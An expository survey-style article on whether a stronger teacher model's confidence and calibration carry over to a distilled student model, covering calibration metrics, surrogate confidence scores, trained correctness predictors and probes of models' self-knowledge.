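# Whether a Stronger Model's Uncertainty Carries Over to a Student Model

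## What a confidence score measures and what distillation copies

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or probabilities of another model, the teacher. Developers of language models mostly use it to get much of a large model's ability into a smaller one that costs less to run. Besides answers, a language model's output contains signs of how likely each answer is to be right, such as the probabilities behind each word or a remark like "I am 80% sure". A student trained on that output may reproduce those signs along with the answers. But the signs describe the teacher's chances of being right, and the student is usually weaker and fails on questions that the teacher gets right.

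### How a student copies a teacher

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Distillation can train the student model on the stronger model's probabilities, or only on its text.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a small classifier to match the probabilities that a large one gave to every class. The probabilities of the wrong classes also carry information. A picture of a BMW, for example, has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far larger chance than of being mistaken for a carrot. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors, and a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large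 network's probabilities, it made 74.

The same idea applies to a language model at each token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the loss at one position as −Σ q(a) log π(a), where a runs over the vocabulary, q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and π(a) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does. These are mostly probabilities of wordings, whereas a classifier's probabilities are confidence scores for the possible answers.

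When the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, a student can be trained on the teacher's text instead. The method in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), designed for translation models, is to train a teacher, collect its high-probability outputs over the training set with beam search, and train the student on those outputs as if they were the reference translations. The student never receives the teacher's probabilities, so it can pick up the teacher's uncertainty only if that uncertainty shows in the text.

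A student trained on fixed text continues from its own words when in use, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts that training never covered. To address this, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student write the text during training while the teacher supplied its token probabilities at every point, a method called on-policy distillation. With a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million, the students' average gain was 2.1 times the gain from the earlier methods on summarization and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

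The teacher does not have to be a bigger model than the student. In self-distillation, it is the same model as the student or another version of it. During training, the teacher's input often includes privileged context, which is extra information, such as a worked solution, that the student will not have when it is used.

All of these losses measure the student's distance from the teacher. Hinton and colleagues recommend adding a term for the true label when there is one, but the distillation loss itself does not depend on how often the student is right.

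### The forms that confidence takes

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 given as the probability that an answer is correct. Researchers use quite different quantities as confidence scores. The simplest is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, often corrected for length. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), this is the only signal that exists by construction, while the others have to be elicited or interpreted. The product depends on wording as well as content, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but are different token sequences.

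Verbalized confidence is a score that the model writes as part of its answer. In a related method, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give a model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability of the reply "true", which they call P(True). Another measure is the agreement rate, the share of many sampled answers to a question that match, whether or not they are correct.

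Other scores need training. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally before producing its output. More generally, a correctness predictor is any model trained to predict whether a given model's answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues also trained one, called P(IK) for "I know", which estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

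A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse. Studies disagree on which of the two is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can change with the measurement method, even for the same answers. "The teacher's confidence" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which form the student copies.

### Calibration and discrimination

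A score is calibrated if answers given confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time, so 70% of answers scored 0.7 are correct. Calibration alone does not make a score useful for finding mistakes. As Lin, Lan and colleagues note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a model that is right half the time can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a score of 0.5.

Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. Uninformative scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score does not change AUROC but can ruin calibration.

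Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The choice of bins can change which method has the lower ECE. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of predictions.

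The Brier score is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence score and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It doesn't require bins. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score.

A more capable model is not necessarily better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with the tuned model used in its normal chat format, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.1%, but ECE also rose, from 0.066 to 0.167. The other five models moved in the same direction.

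### The student's success rate as the target

Calibration and discrimination both measure how confidence scores relate to one model's record of right and wrong answers. Scores that are calibrated against that record can be badly miscalibrated against another model's.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the proper target for a student's confidence as μ(x), the probability that the student answers question x correctly using only the information it will have at deployment. One can estimate this success rate by sampling several of the student's answers and calculating the fraction that are correct. Among confidence scores that depend on the question alone, μ(x) has the lowest expected Brier score. A score for a particular answer can do better, because the student may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

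Suppose we use the teacher's scores in place of μ(x) on two groups of 50 questions. The teacher is right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, and its scores are 0.9 and 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated on its own answers. The student is right 80% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. For the student's answers, the teacher's scores are too high by 0.1 and 0.4, so the ECE is 0.25. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17 in the first group and 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.32 in the second. The average is 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 from a constant score of 0.5.

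Yet the teacher's scores are informative about the student, because they rank the easier group higher. Anyone with enough graded answers from the student can correct the scores by replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.2. This lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.16, while the AUROC stays at 0.80 because the order of the scores doesn't change.

Suppose that the second group has two halves, and that the student is right 0% of the time in one and 40% in the other. The average is still 20%, so the score of 0.2 remains calibrated. But rescaling can't fix the ranking error within the group, because the teacher's score is 0.6 in both halves and any rescaling turns equal scores into equal scores. Scores of 0 for the one half and 0.4 for the other would lower the Brier score to 0.14.

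| Score attached to the student's answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every question | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's scores, 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.80 |
| Rescaled scores, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Scores that separate the halves: 0.8, 0.4 and 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses a general form of this arithmetic, which splits the expected Brier score into three parts. Calibration loss is the squared distance between a score and the average success rate of the questions that share it. Grouping loss is the variance of the success rates among those questions. Irreducible loss comes from the randomness that remains even when every success rate is known. For the teacher's scores on the student's answers, the three losses are 0.085, 0.02 and 0.14, a total of 0.245, and rescaling the scores can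 remove only the calibration loss of 0.085.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. The model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) predicts the outcomes of events and writes a probability with each prediction. Its verbalized confidence ranks the predictions about as well as a probe on its hidden states does (AUROC 0.758 versus 0.756), but the verbalized confidence is less accurate in scale (ECE 0.093 versus 0.044). Predictions stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

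In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence in each answer by how consistent that answer was with repeated answers. Confidence nearly matched accuracy over the whole set, but within nationalities the match was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. They propose calibrating each subgroup separately, which requires knowing which subgroup a question belongs to as well as its confidence score.

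### What "transfer" can mean

Claims that confidence "transfers" from one model to another answer at least three different questions.

One is whether the teacher's score ranks the student's errors. This requires no training. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) scored each GPT-4 answer with the probability that Llama 2 gave its own answer to the same question. They measured average accuracy as the least confident answers were removed, and the borrowed scores did slightly better than GPT-4's verbalized confidence (82.1% against 80.5%). Their explanation is that questions hard for one model tend to be hard for another. A model's scores can even rank another model's errors better than its own. In the two-group example, the teacher's scores reach an AUROC of 0.80 on the student's errors but only 0.70 on the teacher's own, because the student's success rates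 differ more between the groups.

A student that imitates its teacher may not end up calibrated. If it learned to write 0.9 and 0.6 in the right places, it would copy the teacher perfectly and still have an ECE of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues describe a stronger version of the problem in self-distillation, when the teacher has the correct answer in its privileged context. The teacher gives nearly all its probability to confidence statements close to 1.0, and the loss pushes the student towards the same statements. For such cases, Lin and colleagues define a calibration-transfer gap as the worst miscalibration of a teacher's calibrated estimator on text the student wrote. The teacher's calibration does not limit the size of this gap.

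Finally, an outside model may be able to learn the student's errors from its record. This doesn't depend on the outside model's confidence in its own answers, because the training labels show where the student was right and wrong. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained language models on such records in *Generalized Correctness Models*. Llama3-70B, trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, made the right prediction 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, from another developer, reached 78.2% when predicting Llama3-70B's correctness in the same way. In the two-group example, an outside predictor that learned the student's record would arrive at 0.8 and 0.2 without the teacher's scores. It could also separate the two halves if their questions differed in some recognizable way.

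### Confidence in one's own answer and judgement of another's

A teacher can also give two different scores for the same question, one for its own answer and one for the student's. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, the teacher answers Canberra with confidence 0.95, and the student answers Sydney. The teacher's score for Sydney should be at most 0.05, since only one city can be right. The two scores should be the same when the answers agree, but when they differ, a high score for the teacher's answer is no evidence that the student is right.

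Kadavath and colleagues make a related distinction between whether a proposed answer is correct, which is a question about the world, and whether a model will answer correctly, which is a question about that model. They caution that a predictor trained to predict the second may be learning how hard questions are in general. The two tasks also depend on different abilities. When Xiao and colleagues let the predictors see the answers, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama was correct. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the test material, on which it scores 83.5% against Llama's 78.3%. With the answers hidden, the two models predicted about equally well.

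A model's confidence in an answer can depend on whether the answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's, and asked for their confidence in the answer. Averaged over the six models, confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 0.158 with P(True), by 0.181 with a stated percentage, and by 0.268 with verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". A teacher may therefore score its own answer higher than the same answer from a student. With stated percentages, the difference was 0.015 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.354 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, so a correction fitted to one teacher could be far off for another.

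## Using one model's confidence to predict another model's errors

In 2023 the strongest language models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3, did not give users their token probabilities. Users could ask for verbalized confidence, but it was coarse. Across twelve sets of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 gave only eight different scores, and on half of the questions it gave 0.9. Shrivastava and colleagues instead took the score from a second model, the surrogate, whose probabilities they could read. Their method involves no training, so it directly tests whether one model's confidence predicts another model's errors.

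### Borrowed token probabilities

The main version, described earlier, used Llama 2 70B's probability for its own answer as the confidence in GPT-4's answer, even when the two answers differed. The questions came from tests of medicine, law, science and common sense, with up to 250 from each.

Besides AUROC, Shrivastava and colleagues report AUC, the average accuracy as one removes the least confident answers. Random confidence scores give an AUC equal to the model's accuracy on all answers, so the scores should be judged by how far AUC exceeds that accuracy.

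| Model that answers | Accuracy | AUC, own verbalized confidence | AUC, Llama 2's probabilities | AUROC, own verbalized confidence | AUROC, Llama 2's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 80.5% | 82.1% | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 65.5% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 59.0% | 71.9% | 0.514 | 0.708 |

Another model's confidence scores helped GPT-3.5 most, because GPT-3.5's own verbalized confidence was close to useless. For GPT-4, the gain in AUROC was only 0.011 and uneven across datasets. AUC rose on nine of the twelve datasets, but on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.665 to below 0.55.

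Verbalized confidence is a weak baseline. Llama 2's token probabilities ranked its own answers with an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.548 for its verbalized confidence. The experiment shows that another model's probabilities can beat a model's own verbalized confidence, but it does not show whether they would beat GPT-4's own probabilities, which were not available.

Most of these tests used a weaker model's confidence to predict a stronger model's errors, the reverse of distillation. Shrivastava and colleagues also tested the other direction, scoring GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's verbalized confidence. This raised AUC by 5.7 points, less than half the gain from Llama 2's probabilities. GPT-4 was far more accurate than Llama 2, so the form of the confidence mattered more here than the model's ability.

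A surrogate works well when it gets the same questions right and wrong as the main model. The correlation between GPT-4's and Llama 2 70B's records of right and wrong answers was 0.39. GPT-4's correlation with the smaller Llama 2 13B, a worse surrogate, was 0.19.

A correlation of 0.39 limits how well Llama 2 70B's errors can predict GPT-4's. Suppose the score is 1 on every question that Llama 2 70B answers correctly and 0 on the rest. Its AUROC on GPT-4's answers is then ½ + ½ρσ₁/σ₂, where ρ is the correlation and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of Llama 2's and GPT-4's correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). With average accuracies of 58.8% and 73.5%, the AUROC is about 0.72. For the 13B model, with an accuracy of 47.2%, it is about 0.61. So even a score that identified every Llama 2 error would rank many of GPT-4's errors among its correct answers.

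The scale of the scores carried over less well than their order. On GPT-4's answers, Llama 2's probabilities had an average ECE of 0.242, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4's verbalized confidence. One would expect this when scores from a less accurate model are applied to a more accurate model's answers, because the scores would tend to be too low. In distillation, the teacher is more accurate than the student, so its scores would tend to be too high for the student's answers.

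Combining the two models' confidence scores worked better than using either alone. The mixed score is (1 − α)c₁ + αc₂, where c₁ is the main model's verbalized confidence and c₂ is the surrogate's probability. With α = 0.4, the best value for GPT-4, AUC rose to 83.4%, AUROC rose to 0.699, and ECE fell to 0.123. But α = 0.001 ranked answers nearly as well, with an AUC of 83.0% and an AUROC of 0.692. A weight that small can only reorder answers that GPT-4 had scored equally, so most of the gain in ranking came from breaking ties among the answers it had scored 0.9.

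### Scoring the answer that the other model gave

Llama 2's probability in this method doesn't depend on what GPT-4 answered, so a wrong answer, like Sydney in the earlier example, can get a high score. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, removed this flaw by running the second model over the first model's answer. Their main score is the second model's perplexity on that answer,

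exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the answer's tokens, and p is the second model's probability. In their example, one model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The second model gives that token a low probability, so the perplexity is high and flags a likely error.

On MMLU the average AUROC was 0.73, against 0.59 for the entropy of the answering model's own token probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are). The second model did not have to be the stronger one, since the accuracy gap between the two models had almost no correlation with AUROC across the MMLU pairs (0.11). The method did less well on TriviaQA. When Llama-3-8B answered with a reference text, its own perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.885, while Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on the same answers reached only 0.772. Perplexity also only ranks answers,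 and converting it into a calibrated probability of being correct requires graded answers.

Researchers have since applied the idea to agents, models that act through software tools. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) scores an agent's proposed tool call with the token probabilities of a second model, the surrogate, given the context and the tool's specification. But in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which used Qwen-3.8 27B as the surrogate, every way of combining token probabilities over an agent's actions did poorly at separating successes from failures. Multiplying the probabilities gave scores near zero on the harder tasks, because the actions were long and every uncertain token lowered the product. The surrogate also lacks the hidden reasoning that preceded the action for many proprietary agents, which may explain some of the failure.

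### Learning from a record of past answers

All of these scores come from a model that has no data on the other model's past performance. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues illustrate what such data adds with a story about a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Someone who speaks only English can still estimate the chance that Alice is making a mistake by recognizing the language from its sound and checking a spreadsheet of how often she errs in each one. Learning the languages would improve the estimates.

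*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned language models on graded answers to predict whether an answer is correct. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at ranking LLaMA-2 7B's answers by how likely they were to be correct. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

Xiao and colleagues built such records by having each target model, the model whose errors they wanted to predict, write free-form responses to MMLU questions. A judge model then graded each response against the correct answer. Each training example consists of the question, the response, the target's name and a "yes" or "no" for correctness. One target's record provides about 10,000 examples for training and 3,500 for testing. The predictor learns to output the "yes" or "no", and its probability for "yes" is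 the confidence score. In a second setting, the examples leave out the response, so the predictor has to estimate from the question alone whether the target will answer correctly.

The accuracies given earlier for predicting Llama3-70B's success, 77.6% for Llama3-70B itself and 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, come from this second setting. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. AUROC is more informative, because a constant prediction scores only 0.5.

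| Predictor | Target | AUROC, question only | AUROC, response shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |

From the question alone, Qwen and Llama rank Llama's successes about equally well, so Qwen is at no disadvantage when predicting another model. Qwen's lead over Llama is somewhat larger when both predict Qwen's successes (0.763 against 0.732), so self-knowledge may give a small advantage. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, also object that models succeed and fail together on 75–80% of questions, which can hide such an advantage.

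Still, the result is good evidence that a teacher could learn to predict its student's errors, but much weaker evidence that the teacher's confidence transfers. To be calibrated on MMLU, Qwen's scores must average about 0.835 when it predicts whether its own answers are correct and about 0.783 when it predicts whether Llama's are, because those are the two models' accuracies. Its ECE is below 0.03 in both cases, but only because it trained on a separate record of right and wrong answers for each model.

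Two recent studies also suggest that access to a model's record matters more than whether the predictor is the model itself, though they tested predictions of behaviour in general rather than correctness. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read their own measured history and predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.19, while those of an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same history. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B trained on data about their own and each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than an outside model's explanations did, even when the outside model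 was stronger. Explanations may therefore carry information that a list of past results does not, although that experiment did not measure correctness.

### Why it helps to see the answer

When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each predict whether Llama will answer a question correctly, seeing Llama's response helps Qwen far more. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. A predictor that sees only the question can judge whether Llama tends to miss questions of that kind, but one that also sees the response can check whether the answer is true. Greater knowledge should help most on questions that Qwen can answer and Llama can't.

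The same pattern is clearer in Xiao and colleagues' tests within one model family, where the larger model could easily be the smaller one's teacher. They trained three sizes of Gemma 3 to predict whether the 4-billion-parameter version had answered correctly, with its responses shown. The 4B model predicted this correctly 68.7% of the time, the 12B model 81.7% and the 27B model 83.1%. All three trained on the same graded answers and were well calibrated, with ECEs between 0.017 and 0.031, but the 4B model was worse than the larger models at telling its correct answers from its mistakes.

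Suppose a student model names the capitals of 100 countries and gets 60 right, and nothing in its computation distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones. A teacher that knows all the capitals can assign a confidence of 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one, for a Brier score of 0. If we train the student on those confidence scores, it can memorize them for the countries in the training set. On new countries, it can do no better than give every answer 0.6, which is calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.5. To do better, it would need some sign of which answers are wrong, and whether a real student's hidden states contain one is an empirical question.

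A teacher's accurate judgement of the student's answers can be an excellent confidence score, even if it is a poor thing to train the student to reproduce without the teacher. If the teacher stays available after training, we can use its judgement directly.

Kapoor and colleagues tested how much of the prediction comes from checking answers and how much from learning which questions the target model tends to get wrong. They kept the labels for the target model's real answers but replaced the answers with incorrect ones. A predictor trained on this data can learn which questions tend to go wrong, but it can't learn to tell good answers from bad. It did about as well as a probe on frozen hidden states, and much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain no information about the target model's internals, also did about as well as the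 probe. Both sources of information matter, and a fair share of what a simple probe picks up may be available from the text alone.

Xiao and colleagues separate the sources more finely, using Qwen3-8B to predict Llama3.1-8B's correctness:

| What the predictor receives | AUROC, trained on Llama3.1-8B's record | AUROC, trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
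| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

They attribute the last step to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a bare "4". Phrasing is probably only part of the explanation. The full responses average 198 tokens, and those to mathematics questions often contain long reasoning, so the predictor may also be detecting mistakes in that reasoning.

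### One predictor for many models

The right-hand column of the table comes from what Xiao and colleagues call a Generalized Correctness Model. They trained a single Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave it the same amount of training as eight separate predictors, one for each model, received in total.

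For Llama3.1-8B on MMLU, the general predictor had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.890. An untrained P(True) score had an ECE of 0.219 and an AUROC of 0.807, so training improved calibration far more than ranking. The predictor trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record had a slightly better ECE (0.017) but a worse AUROC (0.857), so other models' records add useful information to the target's own. The general predictor also had a much higher AUROC (0.849) than the far larger Llama3-70B's P(True) on its own answers (0.584).

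The predictor even worked on models whose records it had never received. On Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, it reached an AUROC of 0.876 and an ECE of 0.017, both better than those of a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. On Qwen3-32B, the two predictors performed about equally. So in some cases the student's own record is unnecessary, provided that the predictor is given the student's answers and has been trained on many other models. When Xiao and colleagues removed the target model's name from the input, in the version that shows only the chosen option, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Much of what the predictor learns must therefore be common to many models, namely which questions are hard and which answers are wrong.

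A predictor can have a high AUROC on a student's answers while capturing little of what distinguishes that student from other models. If the student has an unusual weakness, for example in a subject where other models do well, a general predictor may miss it unless its training data includes the student's own results.

Transferring a predictor to new questions was harder than transferring it to new models. Xiao and colleagues applied the predictor trained on MMLU to Llama3.1-8B's answers on TriviaQA. It ranked the answers by likelihood of being correct about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895), but its probabilities were less well calibrated (ECE of 0.105 against 0.023).

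This kind of error can be corrected with little data. A smooth curve fitted on 5% of the TriviaQA record, roughly 700 graded answers, mapped the predictor's scores to the observed rates of correct answers. This lowered ECE to 0.031 and left AUROC unchanged. Training on MMLU and TriviaQA together also improved the ranking, but it did not replace calibration on the dataset in question. For Llama3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the joint predictor had an AUROC of 0.910 and an ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.905 and 0.029 for a general predictor trained on TriviaQA alone.

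A capable enough predictor can benefit from the target's record without any training. For each new question, Xiao and colleagues retrieved the five most similar examples from that record and put them in the predictor's prompt. When Qwen3-32B judged Gemma3-27B's answers this way, the AUROC of its verbalized confidence rose from 0.725 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not become more accurate. The trained 8B predictor did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.865 on the same target, and took about 0.125 seconds per answer, compared with 2.6 seconds for the retrieval method.

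Even smaller predictors may be enough for some purposes. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trains an external predictor for models available only through a paid API, and the predictor's 0.8-billion-parameter version matched the AUROC of the largest. A model that small is unlikely to know more than the models it scores, so it presumably relies more on patterns in questions and answers than on checking facts. That would make it a better guide than a large, knowledgeable judge to what a student could learn about itself.

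### Reusing the rule instead of the score

A predictor trained on one model can also work on another when its inputs come from the second model's own behaviour. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) uses inputs that measure how much a model's answers vary. The method samples several answers to a question, then samples again after minor changes to the wording, such as paraphrasing the question, reordering its sentences or dropping words like "the". For each kind of change, it counts the distinct meanings among the answers and measures how many words they share. A logistic regression fitted to about 1,000 graded examples then uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

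Pedapati and colleagues fitted the regression to one model and applied it to others on the same dataset. On TriviaQA, a regression fitted to Llama-2-13B ranked GPT-4's answers with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.96 for one fitted to GPT-4. A regression fitted to GPT-4 reached 0.85 on Llama's answers, compared with 0.88 for one fitted to Llama. Transfer was sometimes worse. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the regression fitted to Llama reached 0.79 on Flan-UL2's answers, compared with 0.87 for one fitted to Flan-UL2.

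This approach estimates a new model's uncertainty from that model's own answers, using a rule learned from another model. The rule is something like "answers that change when the wording changes are often wrong", and it seems to hold for many models. This kind of transfer is more promising for a student than copying the teacher's scores, because the student gets a low score when its own answers vary, even if the teacher's don't. However, the evidence covers only the order of the scores. Pedapati and colleagues measured the transfer with AUROC and with accuracy after rejecting uncertain answers, and neither measure would detect scores that were all too high.

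### When the student changes

Every method that learns from a record depends on that record still describing the model, but a student in training improves on some questions and may get worse on others. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) tests how long a predictor stays useful as the model changes. It trains a separate confidence model, called a companion, alongside a language model, then applies the companion from one stage of training to the language model at another. Across six such pairings, AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893 and ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. Transfer was less reliable when the language model had gone through a different kind of training that made it reason about its confidence, probably because this changed its internal representations more. A predictor can therefore stay useful after moderate changes in the student, but its scale needs checking against fresh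 answers, especially after a change in the training method.

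## Questions on which two models disagree

If two models succeed and fail on the same questions, any score that fits one model's results also fits the other's. Many pairs of models nearly do, so a test over all questions can hide a mismatch between one model's scores and the other's results.

Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, and on the other 20, the split questions, A alone is right on 10 and B alone is right on 10. A score based only on question difficulty could assign 1 to the questions both get right, 0 to those both get wrong, and 0.5 to the split questions. This score would be perfectly calibrated for both models and have an AUROC of 0.98 for both, even though it contains no information specific to either. Its inability to tell the models apart shows up only on the split questions, where it is 0.5 whichever model is right.

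| Score applied to B's answers | AUROC, all 100 questions | AUROC, 20 split questions |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty alone | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 1 where A is right, 0 where A is wrong | 0.79 | 0 |
| 1 where B is right, 0 where B is wrong | 1 | 1 |

The second row matches A's successes perfectly. It also looks reasonable as a score for B over all the questions, even though it ranks the ones on which the models disagree exactly backwards for B.

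Current models often fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. The average correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers was 0.53, and all 67 models failed on the same 17 problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models more often make the same mistakes when both are accurate or when they share a developer or architecture. A teacher and its student often share a developer, which should make their records more alike, but their difference in ability should make them less alike.

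### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK), their predictor of whether a model will answer correctly, on 30 sampled answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 of the answers were correct, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the prediction approximates the model's success rate. They added an output to the model that gives this probability at the last token of the question, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. For their 52-billion-parameter model, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but a good measure of general difficulty might have scored as high.

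They therefore compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each model then learned to predict P(IK) from its own right and wrong answers. On the TriviaQA test set, 650 questions were answered correctly only by A and 826 only by B.

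| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only A gets right | 826 questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's score | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Within each column, both models answer the same questions, so difficulty can't explain why the model that was right has the higher score. A general tendency for one model to score higher can't explain it either, because the order reverses between the columns. P(IK) therefore reflects something specific to each model, but not much. The differences are 0.054 and 0.069, while a perfect predictor's would be close to 1.

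This part could come from the training labels, since each predictor had learned from a different record. To test whether a model also has an advantage in predicting itself, Kadavath and colleagues trained four predictors, one for each combination of starting model and record.

| Starting model | AUROC (Brier score), predicting A | AUROC (Brier score), predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 (0.149) | 0.846 (0.158) |
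| B | 0.863 (0.150) | 0.872 (0.144) |

Starting from A made no difference for predicting A, but starting from B helped for predicting B. The results were similar when only the questions on which the two models disagree were counted, and the researchers call the outcome "mixed but encouraging".

Two small effects would account for all four AUROCs. A model would gain 0.013 from predicting itself, and starting from B rather than A would add 0.013 whichever model is being predicted. The effects would cancel in predictions of A's record and add up to 0.026 in predictions of B's. The second effect is plausible because B answered 176 more questions correctly than A. The same arithmetic gives a self-prediction advantage of 0.0125 when applied to the question-only AUROCs that Xiao and colleagues report for Qwen and Llama. Each estimate rests on one pair of models, so the match may be luck. But both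 suggest that, over all questions, a model's private knowledge of its own chances of answering correctly adds only about 0.01 to AUROC.

### Probes on a model's own hidden states

Ashuach and colleagues looked for such private knowledge in hidden states. They gave questions to a model, the target, and took its hidden states at the last token before it began to answer. They trained a linear probe on those states to predict whether the target would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained probes on the same labels using a different model's hidden states for the same questions. If the target's states contain private knowledge, the probe trained on them should predict more accurately.

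The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Three of the five datasets test factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its supporting documents), and two test mathematics (MATH, which has competition problems, and GSM1K, which has school-level word problems). On the full test sets, only Gemma's own states had an advantage, and only on the factual datasets. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, which suggests that its advantage came from better representations in general rather than self-knowledge.

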